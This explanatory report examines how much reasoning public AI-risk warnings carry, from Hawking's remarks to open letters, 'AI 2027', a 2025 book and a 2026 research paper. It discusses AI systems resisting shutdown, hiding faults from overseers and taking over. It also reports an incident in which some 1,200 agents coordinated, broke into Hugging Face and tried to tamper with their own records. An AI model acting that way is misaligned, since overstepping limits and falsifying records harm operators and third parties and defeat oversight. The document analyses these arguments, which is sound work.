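# How public discussion of AI risk relates to the arguments behind expert warnings

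## What the warnings claim and the arguments for them

In recent years some of the best-known computer scientists, along with company heads and laboratory staff, have warned in public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might kill everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the dangers of AI. The same year hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In this report, a warning means any public statement that advanced AI may cause a catastrophe, whether or not the speaker gives reasons.

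The shortest version of the warning is "AI could kill us all". A researcher who believes it and has an hour to explain why will mostly talk about how engineers train AI systems, what those systems may come to do, and why a very capable system with the wrong goal would be hard to stop. Someone who hears only the short version can believe it or not, but has no argument to check.

Superintelligence means an AI system that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, so a misaligned system has goals that do not match. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people can no longer stop or correct. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Speakers on both sides use such terms loosely.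 *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns of extinction, used "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably. It also found that Joy Buolamwini, who criticises the focus on extinction, moved between weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without saying so.

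### The loss-of-control argument

The most prominent argument behind the warnings concerns loss of control, and parts of it date from the first years of the computer. In one of the earliest warnings, in 1951, the British mathematician Alan Turing called thinking machines a remote prospect but "not astronomically remote", and added that "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic*. He offered very little argument for this, only a sentence saying that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Readers still disagree about whether he meant it. A 2018 essay on Oxford University Press's blog takes the remarks as mockery, since Turing cited Samuel Butler's satire *Erewhon* and joked that the pig or the rat might supersede us too.

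Later writers supplied the premises. In order, they run:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability in nearly every intellectual task, perhaps quickly.
2. Such systems will pursue goals.
3. Nobody can yet reliably set those goals, or verify which goals a system has.
4. Power, resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal.
5. A system far more capable than people would prevail over people who resisted it.

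The conclusion is that people who build such a system with present methods may lose control of it, and that everyone may die as a result. There is no official version of the argument. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics tell them that their work will destroy the world, complain that they have no standard argument to answer. They consider *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the closest thing to one. Writing out the steps is still useful because, as the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) observes in *The Singularity*, it lets a reader see exactly what an opponent has to deny and what else the opponent must then accept.

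Ability comes first. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The current name for the process is recursive self-improvement: AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Good was no prophet of doom. He thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early, though he attached a condition, that it be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. (Chalmers's quotation of the passage stops just before the condition.)

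In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth rates that enthusiasts assume beyond that point. Intelligence that doubled every two years would still need twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In the model in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), it grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Thorstad objects that good ideas tend to become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling hardware capacity at regular intervals, but research productivity fell eighteen-fold, so they needed enormous increases in labour and money to keep up that pace.

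A defender can answer that AI researchers would themselves be labour that a company can copy. Chalmers notes that Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, considered a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers in 1985. Whether the copies would more than offset falling research productivity is an empirical question that neither Good's reasoning nor Thorstad's can settle. A defender can also argue for the risk without an intelligence explosion. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, allows that minds only slightly better than ours might reach destructive ideas, and that AI might gain power gradually. Thorstad's objection therefore greatly weakens the case for a takeover within days, but does much less to weaken the case for a slow one. A slow takeover would, however, give people time to notice mistakes and correct them.

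The premise that such systems will pursue goals means only that their behaviour steers toward some outcome and adjusts when something gets in the way, as a chess program's does toward checkmate. It does not assume that machines share human nature. The same AI Impacts essay gives reasons to expect goal-directed behaviour: it is worth money, training may produce it unintentionally, and a system with a little of it may acquire more over time.

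Some people reply that a machine would have to be conscious before it could threaten anyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists this among common misconceptions, and Chalmers shows why it fails. He measures intelligence by a system's outputs, and a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it felt anything. A better objection is that AI could remain a tool. In *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, Grace and Young (2024) include the counterargument that people own plenty of software that far outclasses them at its job and have not lost power to it. But customers will pay for a system that completes a whole task, so companies have a reason to build goal-directed systems even if tools are safer.

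It is hard to give a machine the right goal, as the mathematician Norbert Wiener recognised in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), when the best learning machines played checkers. He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His examples were a bottle factory that maximises output until unsalable bottles bankrupt its owner, and a war machine that learns from war games. If the rules for victory in the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win by the game's rules at the cost of national survival.

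*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a toy model to illustrate a related worry, that a strong optimiser can entirely sacrifice one thing people care about even if its score counts everything they care about. In the model, a system's score in a kitchen, V(m, s), always rises with the number of meals prepared, m, and with customer satisfaction, s. But the kitchen has physical limits, and among the combinations it can produce, the highest score may come from making as many meals as possible with zero satisfaction. The paper does not present the model as a faithful picture of the real problem, and it shows only that such outcomes are possible, not that they are likely.

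Verifying a modern AI system's goals is a separate problem. Developers start with a random network and adjust it repeatedly until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals line by line, so they can inspect mainly its behaviour. *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, describes AI systems as "grown not crafted". Soares also argues in the episode that humanity gets no second try with superintelligence.

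Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute rejects this part of the argument. In an interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, she says she does not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Today's language models are some evidence for her view, since they learn from human writing and usually work out what people mean. Bostrom's answer, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A confidence trickster, for example, understands his victim's wishes very well but does not serve them. The thesis shows that an intelligent system could have bad goals, but not how often training would produce one. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, counts the difficulty of alignment among the questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle. The premise is more modest than their book,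 since it requires only that nobody can reliably align AI now.

Warnings that a slightly wrong goal could lead to disaster, and not just a bad product, rely on the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence*, drawing on earlier work by Steve Omohundro. The thesis is that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, keeping one's present goal, acquiring resources and becoming more capable, help with almost any final aim. A system that has been switched off cannot finish its task, so the off switch is an obstacle whatever the task is, even if the system has no malice toward people.

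But the thesis is about what would help a system achieve its goals, which doesn't settle what the system will do. A billion dollars would help with almost any plan in life, yet few people devote their lives to getting it. Grace and Young add that the reasoning seems to apply to corporations too, so anyone who uses it needs to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. The natural explanation is that grabbing power is hard and usually fails, and that corporations consist of people, whom laws and rivals restrain. These obstacles would be smaller for a sufficiently capable system. That reply is fair, but it works only if the system is that capable, so the argument then depends on the claim that the system would prevail.

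Yudkowsky and Soares compare a contest between humans and a much smarter AI to chess, where modern programs easily beat the best human players. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorted speakers' reasoning about AI risk into chains. Six chains, from four speakers, made a similar argument that a vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit a less intelligent one. The longer chain, from misaligned goals through self-preservation to extinction, was more common, with fourteen instances from twelve speakers.

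Turing suggested turning off a machine's power "at strategic moments", but Wiener explained in 1960 why being able to act may not be enough. A patient with ataxia may have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense his body's position. People who cannot follow a fast machine are in a similar state, and may learn only after it has finished that they should have stopped it. If staying on also helps the system reach its goal, then so does hiding anything that would make people turn it off.

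The more troublesome objection is that intelligence is only one form of power. Grace and Young remark that elephants are much cleverer than beetles and have not obviously dominated them. Powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually gained independence. Chess also overstates the machine's advantage, because the two sides start equal on a small board with fixed rules, whereas in the real world people start with the armies and the power stations. The argument relies most on analogy here. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that proponents consider it impossible to predict precisely what an escaped superintelligence would do. That does not satisfy critics who demand a concrete path to extinction.

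All five premises have to hold. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes the same point about Yudkowsky and Soares, whose claim it breaks into four parts that must all be true. A reader who gives each of the five premises a 90 percent chance, assuming the ones before it, arrives at 59 percent for all five together. At 50 percent each, the result is 3 percent. Two people can therefore disagree about each premise without either being unreasonable, and reach very different overall probabilities.

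Informed readers who have examined the case in detail tend not to be certain either way. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* calls it "suggestive but not watertight". Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, concluded that extreme confidence is hard to justify in either direction, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* repeats her conclusion. In *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Clara Collier finds premises that the book does not fully explain, but this criticism does not make the premises themselves more or less likely to be true.

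One popular objection is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI does now, such as bias and misinformation, feeds hype, and lets technology executives dominate the debate. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, find no evidence that this talk caused the investment in AI. They argue that the success of ChatGPT explains both more simply. They may dismiss the concern about executives too quickly, since they concede that executives are prominent in the debate. The objection is about what deserves attention and doesn't dispute any premise of the loss-of-control argument, which could be both sound and distracting.

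### Misuse, gradual loss of influence and other cases for concern

The 3 percent in the example above is the chance of catastrophe by one route, and there are others, so rejecting one of the five premises does not refute every warning. Grace and Young's list for AI Impacts contains ten arguments.

Three of the ten arguments give different reasons to expect much the same catastrophe: competent agents will have goals at odds with ours, AI will amount to a second and superior species, and engineers are building powerful black boxes that they do not understand. Two are about people losing influence over what happens, either because AI systems make most of the decisions or because events move too fast for anyone to choose. Two more are about what people could do with AI. It could speed up the invention of catastrophic tools and widen access to them, or it could give some group the power to build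 a future that most other people would regard as a disaster. Another is that fiercer competition could push everyone into choices that nobody wants. The last two are that AI will have large impacts, which tend to bring large risks, and that experts take extinction seriously. AI Impacts cautions that the arguments often share scenarios and evidence, so having ten of them does not make the case ten times as strong.

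Misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm, is easy to confuse with loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Urbina and others, who showed that a system for designing medicines could readily generate thousands of candidate chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known agent. The system did what its users asked, so the danger did not depend on hidden goals or resistance to shutdown. Perfectly aligning a system with its user would make matters worse if the user were a murderer. The doubts about misuse also differ from those about loss of control. A technology can exist without anyone using it, and a weapon capable of killing everybody may not be feasible soon, even with AI's help.

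People could gradually lose influence over their own future even if nobody means harm. As AI systems become better than people at making decisions, firms, governments and private citizens hand decisions over one at a time, each for a sensible reason. Eventually people have little influence left, and the future may go badly for them. AI Impacts calls this "loss of control via inferiority", an unfortunate name because no system has to act against anyone's intentions. The counterargument is that companies are already more competent than any individual, and customers cope by tracking which ones deserve trust and taking their business elsewhere. People might make AI systems compete for them in the same way.

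The phrase "AI could kill us all" covers all of these scenarios, but their remedies have little in common. For example, screening synthetic DNA orders would hinder a bioterrorist but do nothing about an AI system that resists shutdown.

### Argument and testimony

The last item in the list of ten, the appeal to expert opinion, differs in kind from the rest. It is testimony, which offers someone's word as the reason to believe a claim instead of giving premises and the steps that lead from them to a conclusion. Another AI Impacts page, *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, explicitly leaves out evidence from opinion.

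A passage in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, is a clean specimen of testimony. It supports the claim that misaligned AI poses a significant threat with the signatories of the 2023 statement and with Bengio's estimate of a twenty percent chance of catastrophe. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contributes an estimate of 10 to 25 percent. The passage also cites a survey in which 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Each item tells a reader who believes the conclusion, or how firmly. A reader who wanted to know why they believe it would have to look elsewhere. (The slang for such a personal estimate is p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause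 human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.)

Testimony can be good evidence. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never read a study of it. But relying on testimony means judging the speaker's competence, honesty and past record, and Grace and Young write that, to their knowledge, none of the relevant expert groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. An argument, unlike a list of signatures of any length, has premises that a listener can challenge. Someone who thinks that good ideas get harder to find, or that elephants do not rule beetles, can say which premise is in doubt.

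### Five questions to ask of a warning

Real statements usually mix the two, so it helps to have a rough measure of how much reasoning has come through. Five questions serve:

1. What is claimed?
2. By what steps would it happen?
3. Under which conditions, and by when?
4. How sure is the speaker, and why?
5. Who disagrees, and why?

They measure how much reasoning a text carries and have no bearing on whether the reasoning is any good. A false argument can answer all five, and a true warning can answer none. An invented example shows how they work:

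> "Within ten years AI will be smarter than all of us, and it could wipe out the human race," a prize-winning computer scientist said on Monday. "I'd put the chance at one in five."

The quotation contains a full answer to at most one of the questions and partial answers to two. The claim, human extinction, is clear enough, but the speaker doesn't say whether AI would cause it by itself or while people were using it. Nor does the speaker explain how AI being smarter would lead to it wiping people out, so the reader has to supply nearly all of the argument. The ten years apply to the first half of the sentence and perhaps not to the second. No conditions are stated, so the danger could depend on how companies build the systems or could arise regardless. The speaker gives a degree of confidence but no basis for it except, by implication, the prize, and mentions no disagreement.

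The same scientist might have said:

> "If companies build systems far more capable than we are before anyone can check what goals those systems have, one of them could resist being switched off and succeed. I'd put the chance of that at one in five by 2040, mostly because our tests keep missing faults. Colleagues who disagree expect progress to be slow enough for us to fix those faults."

Every question now has at least a partial answer. The second version doesn't prove anything, and a critic would immediately challenge the words "and win". But it gives the critic specific words to challenge, and it takes the speaker only about twenty seconds longer to say.

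## How much argument a statement, letter, essay or book carries

### Remarks

In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking warned about AI in a newspaper article in May and again in a BBC interview in December. Both warnings came from the same person in the same year, so most of the difference between them comes from their form.

In his famous December warning, Hawking said, "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He was answering a question about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, which involved a basic form of AI, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. His sentence answers only the first of the five questions, and only loosely, because "full" AI has no definition and "could" is compatible with one chance in two or one in a million.

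Hawking went on to say that such an AI would "take off on its own, and re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. This is Good's intelligence explosion followed by a version of the claim that a far more capable system would prevail. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time" and thought nobody could know whether a smarter machine would help us, ignore us or destroy us. The headline gave only the conclusion and Hawking's name, so people had to read the whole report to find two of the five premises and a dissenting view.

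Hawking wrote the May article with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* makes a real argument in about 500 words. The four wrote that no physical law prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. They argued that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, and might then outsmart financial markets, manipulate leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They warned that AI might be the last big event in human history "unless we learn how to avoid the risks", and complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes was doing serious research on those risks.

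But Hawking and his three colleagues never explain why a machine with such powers would turn them against people. They don't discuss what goals the machine would have, why engineers might fail to set them, or why the machine would resist being switched off. They write that the long-term impact of AI depends on "whether it can be controlled at all", which raises the alignment problem, but they give no reason to think it is hard. They give no probability, and the only opponents they mention are people tempted to dismiss the whole idea as science fiction. Even with 500 words, they defend only the first and last premises and skip most of those in between.

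Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, supplied an image for that middle part in October 2014. "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon," he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he described the man with the pentagram and the holy water who is sure he can control the demon (Fortune, 2014). A longer extract from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge includes his hedge ("If I had to guess") and his wish for regulators to step in before people did "something very foolish".

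Comparing AI to a demon suggests that its builders may be overconfident about controlling it, which Hawking's sentence does not. The comparison is otherwise a poor guide to the argument, because a demon is malicious before anyone summons it, while the loss-of-control argument requires no malice, only a goal that people did not intend. It also gives listeners who find it silly no information about AI that would help them judge whether it is.

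### Short statements with many signatures

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a 22-word warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Read literally, this sentence is about priorities. It assumes the risk exists, just as "fixing the hole in the roof should be a priority" assumes there is a hole, so it gives a doubter no premise about AI to dispute. It partly answers the first of the five questions by naming extinction as the outcome, but it doesn't specify whether AI would do the killing or people would do it with AI's help. It doesn't address the other four questions.

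The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. In a preamble more than three times as long, they said people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They hoped to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern, meaning that everybody would know it and know that everybody else did too. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told the New York Times that the organisers had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message", as techyes quotes him. This is a better explanation for the lack of remedies than for the lack of reasons. HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter* summarises the same interview more broadly, saying the brevity was meant to unite experts who might disagree on specifics. For example, a signatory who feared engineered pandemics and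 one who feared a rogue superintelligence could both accept the 22-word statement.

The one-sentence statement worked very well for collecting signatures. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, as did Hinton, Bengio and both writers of the standard AI textbook, but nobody from Meta's leadership did. Its brevity also made the meaning of each signature clear, because a person who signs one sentence has presumably read it and agrees with it.

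Hendrycks told ABC, the Australian broadcaster, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", according to Vincent in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, but the public was told little beyond the stakes. The organisers had room to give reasons in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), but filled it with a poll, a list of distinguished signatories, and comparisons with the atomic bomb and with pandemics before COVID-19. Those comparisons show that it can be wise to prepare early for a real danger, but not that this danger is real. The press release's headline also went further than the signatories had, by putting the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed that the two risks deserve comparable priority, which is compatible with one being much larger than the other.

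*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the complaints that researchers on present-day harms and researchers on alignment make about each other. The complaints against the alignment side include that it draws faulty analogies with nuclear weapons and that it does not describe how AI poses an existential risk. The second complaint is true of the statement but unfair to the literature as a whole, because people had been writing out the steps by which it could for decades.

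In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the pause letter of March 2023, asked for much more than making AI risk a priority. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A paragraph of context defines superintelligence, notes that leading companies aim to build it in the coming decade, and lists worries that range from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to extinction.

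The demand implies that scientists do not now agree that anyone could build such a system safely. But the two conditions are only for lifting the ban, and a reader still doesn't learn what would go wrong without it. There are 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. In its newsletter, the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from left and right. The list of worries makes the signatures harder to interpret, because someone who feared only for jobs could sign in good conscience, so the total doesn't show how many people expect AI to kill everyone.

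"Pacing the Frontier", which employees of the leading AI companies published in July 2026, is about 150 words long. It is nearly the reverse of the 2023 statement, because it describes how the danger could arise without naming the catastrophe. Its signatories say that companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then accelerate beyond people's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems", and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing development, but they don't ask for a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The text doesn't mention death or extinction, so a reader who had not met the warnings before might think the problem is one of management.

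In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) approves of the omission. He thinks the letter goes about as far as it could without losing signatories. By the time he wrote, it had 1,224 of them and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nate Soares, whose objections Mowshowitz reprints at length, calls it "softpedaling". The letter opens by saying that a dramatically better future is possible but "not guaranteed". Soares replies that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 percent or 90 percent, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, somebody would close it.

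Soares's strongest criticism concerns the phrase "address emerging risks". He suspects that readers will think of present faults, such as models breaking out of their test environments, while signatories have in mind machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz concedes that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and defends it. He may well be right about how to get a government to act. But Soares has the better argument about informing the public, because a phrase that writers and readers understand differently is a bad way to tell people what the signatories believe. OpenAI also helped shape the petition's language, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman, in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

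Lack of space can't fully explain what the letter leaves out, because some signatories added comments that were shorter and blunter. One, at Google DeepMind, stated the premise about unverifiable goals in a single sentence, writing that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which people must coordinate "to survive". In a copy of the list saved on the first day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), 70 of the 1,134 signatories had left a comment. Gao could write his without anyone's agreement, but a joint text has to suit every signatory whose name the organisers want, and signatories usually disagree about the reasons.

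### The pause letter and the people who signed it

The pause letter of March 2023, published two months before the 22-word statement, included more of the reasons. The Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter's best-known passage, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, consists of four questions about whether people should let machines flood public debate with propaganda, automate every job, build nonhuman minds that might one day "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", or risk losing control of civilisation.

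These four dangers have different reasons behind them, and because the letter poses them as questions, it doesn't assert that any of them will happen. It does assert that laboratories are racing to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". The letter therefore provides one premise of the loss-of-control argument, a motive for haste, and a clear remedy. It also has footnotes, though some of the researchers it cited objected to how their work was used. But it doesn't estimate how likely the dangers are or explain how a system that people can't predict would come to replace people.

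For *Why They're Worried* (2023), a course paper that was not peer reviewed, MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked early signatories why they had signed. They sent 143 messages, writing to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory with an MIT connection. They received 37 contributions, some through online forms, and spoke to 21 signatories in person.

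Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Several thought a pause was unrealistic or even the wrong step. According to the students, a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcome that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

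People signed the letter because they wanted AI development to slow down in general and wanted to attract attention. Some hoped to give companies an excuse for caution. Others wanted to reach regulators or the public, and Baeza-Yates thought the letter had "a potential for public impact" because of its main signatories. They worried mostly about misinformation, fraud, people growing attached to chatbots, lost jobs, weapons, badly paid content moderators, and a few companies gathering too much power, rather than the extinction risk the letter is famous for. A few did share that concern. James Koppel, who had done research on programming tools at MIT, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 percent chance of eradicating humankind.

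The sample is small and probably skewed. About a quarter of those the students contacted replied, and people with unusual reasons for signing may have been keener to explain them. The paper also gives few counts, so "a large majority" is hard to check. Even so, only a very odd sample would contain this many objections to the text from people who had signed it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said he weighed up the letter as a whole: "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe." That is a sensible way to decide whether to sign, but it makes a signature on a long text weak evidence that the signer agrees with any particular line. The interviews therefore don't support citing all the pause letter's signatories as experts who feared extinction.

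The interviews are also relevant to the dispute Bristow and colleagues describe between two groups of researchers. Critics objected that the letter gave too much attention to speculative risks and too little to harms the industry was already causing. Many of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had signed the letter even though they would have agreed with this criticism.

### Scenarios

A long text has room to set out its argument, and in April 2025 a small non-profit called the AI Futures Project used that room to tell a story. In "AI 2027", Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, and four co-authors follow a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. OpenBrain automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and a later model turns out to have goals that its makers did not intend. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company continues, and in 2030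 its AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control, although power ends up with a small group.

Shorter forms don't answer the questions about steps and timing as fully. A reader who wonders how software could kill anyone, or why nobody would stop it, gets an answer specific enough to dispute. The dates can also be proved wrong, which is a strength. The authors have since revised their forecasts, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites their November 2026 update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

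The same detail also makes a story less likely, because each added event is one more thing that has to happen. The figures below are invented for a scenario loosely like the darker ending. Each is the chance of a step, given that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | This exact scenario | Any version of it |
|---|---|---|
| A company automates AI research | 40% (in 2027) | 80% (at any time) |
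| A rival country steals a model | 50% | not needed |
| A later model has goals nobody intended | 50% | 50% |
| The company presses on despite warning signs | 50% | 50% |
| The model kills nearly everyone | 30% (with biological weapons) | 60% (by any means) |
| All the steps together | 1.5% | 12% |

The person who chose these numbers should consider the general claim eight times as likely as the scenario. Few people react that way after reading a good story. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated the effect with professional forecasters in the early 1980s. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second group gave the higher figure, even though an invasion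 of Poland was only one of the things that could lead to a suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to picture.

So "AI 2027" may leave some readers more worried than its reasoning warrants, if they let the vivid plot raise their estimate of the risk. Sceptics can just as easily make the opposite mistake. Pointing out that China may never steal the model, or that 2027 looks too early, makes the left-hand column smaller but may barely change the right-hand one. To bring the 12 percent down, a sceptic would have to challenge the steps that both columns share.

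### The book

The first part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025, is argument. The second describes one extinction scenario, and the third discusses what to do. The title alone gives more information than most short warnings, because it states the outcome, the condition for it and, by leaving out "might", how sure the two men are.

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives no reason to believe that its second half follows from its first, although International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* calls the title "the argument". The article then gives three reasons in one sentence: AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, the goals that developers specify in training will not last once a system can rewrite itself, and engineers cannot inspect the plans of a neural network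 that they have grown rather than designed. That is a respectable amount of argument for one sentence, but it omits why the system would want anything that requires getting rid of people, and why it would succeed. It also suggests that training instils the intended goals, whereas the book's main complaint about training is that developers fail to do this, so a system could go wrong without rewriting anything.

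Because the book set out a full argument, reviewers could choose which premises to dispute, and they concentrated on two. Collier mainly objects that the book relies on a fast leap from AI systems that people can correct to one they can't, without properly defending it. The claim that humanity gets only one try is most convincing if such a leap happens. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu dispute the claim that AI would have alien goals. They object that it rests on analogies, mainly with evolution, when present systems offer evidence that could be examined directly. The review in Lawfare also treats the difficulty of alignment as unsettled.

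These reviewers give much less attention to the other three premises: that capable systems will pursue goals, that power is useful for nearly every goal, and that a superintelligence would beat people who resisted it. They say little about the last, which is surprising because much of the support for it is analogy, and Grace and Young's elephants and beetles could easily be used to argue against it. A reader who knew the book only through its reviews might conclude that the whole case depends on alignment and the speed of progress. Informed people probably disagree most about those two premises, but refuting any of the other three would also defeat the argument.

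### A research paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) sets out what is known about how much automated research would speed up AI progress, which is a single step in the argument. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Pachocki and Clark had both signed "Pacing the Frontier", whose signatories admit that this speed-up is hard to predict.

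They treat recursive self-improvement as growth in a research workforce increasingly made up of AI systems. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies now employ. They also list what might stop the growth: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need scarce computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes, such as three-month training runs, take time.

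The paper turns Thorstad's objection, that research productivity falls, into a quantity that researchers can try to measure. This quantity, *r*, is the returns to research effort, or roughly the number of times that AI software doubles in efficiency when the research effort behind it doubles. If AI systems do all the research, doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. Progress then fades if *r* is below 1, because each improvement leads to a smaller one. It continues at the same pace if *r* is exactly 1 and accelerates if *r* is above 1.

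Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. Both are big assumptions. The data are limited, and Chan and colleagues report that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if the experiments researchers must run grow in proportion to the biggest training runs. Nobody yet knows whether they do. There is only indirect evidence on tasks that resist automation and hardly any on slow processes. Chan and colleagues conclude that a coherent path to an explosion exists and fits the evidence so far, but that the gains from automation have not yet reached the point where one would start.

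Of all the warnings here, this one best explains how sure the speakers are and why. It grades the evidence on each objection separately and gives no overall probability, which would hide how uneven the evidence is. It is somewhat weaker on who disagrees, because it treats objections as frictions and rarely names the people who raise them.

Chan and colleagues spend a few paragraphs on the step from an intelligence explosion to a catastrophe. They argue that people who take less part in research lose both the chance and the skill to notice faults, and they offer one piece of direct evidence. In July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work on security tests in isolation, coordinated over a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own records. The incident shows that present systems can act together against their operators'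 instructions, but not that they have lasting goals or could hold out against people trying to stop them. Extinction appears at the end of one sentence, as the most extreme possible outcome of losing control, with two references to other work.

One of the 22 authors is Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. He had also signed the pause letter and the 22-word statement. When Struckman interviewed him in 2023, he explained Wiener's worry about goals in only a few sentences: you ask for something, but "not what you should have asked for". Neither the statement he signed a few weeks later nor the paper includes that explanation, and the paper assumes that some systems will be misaligned.

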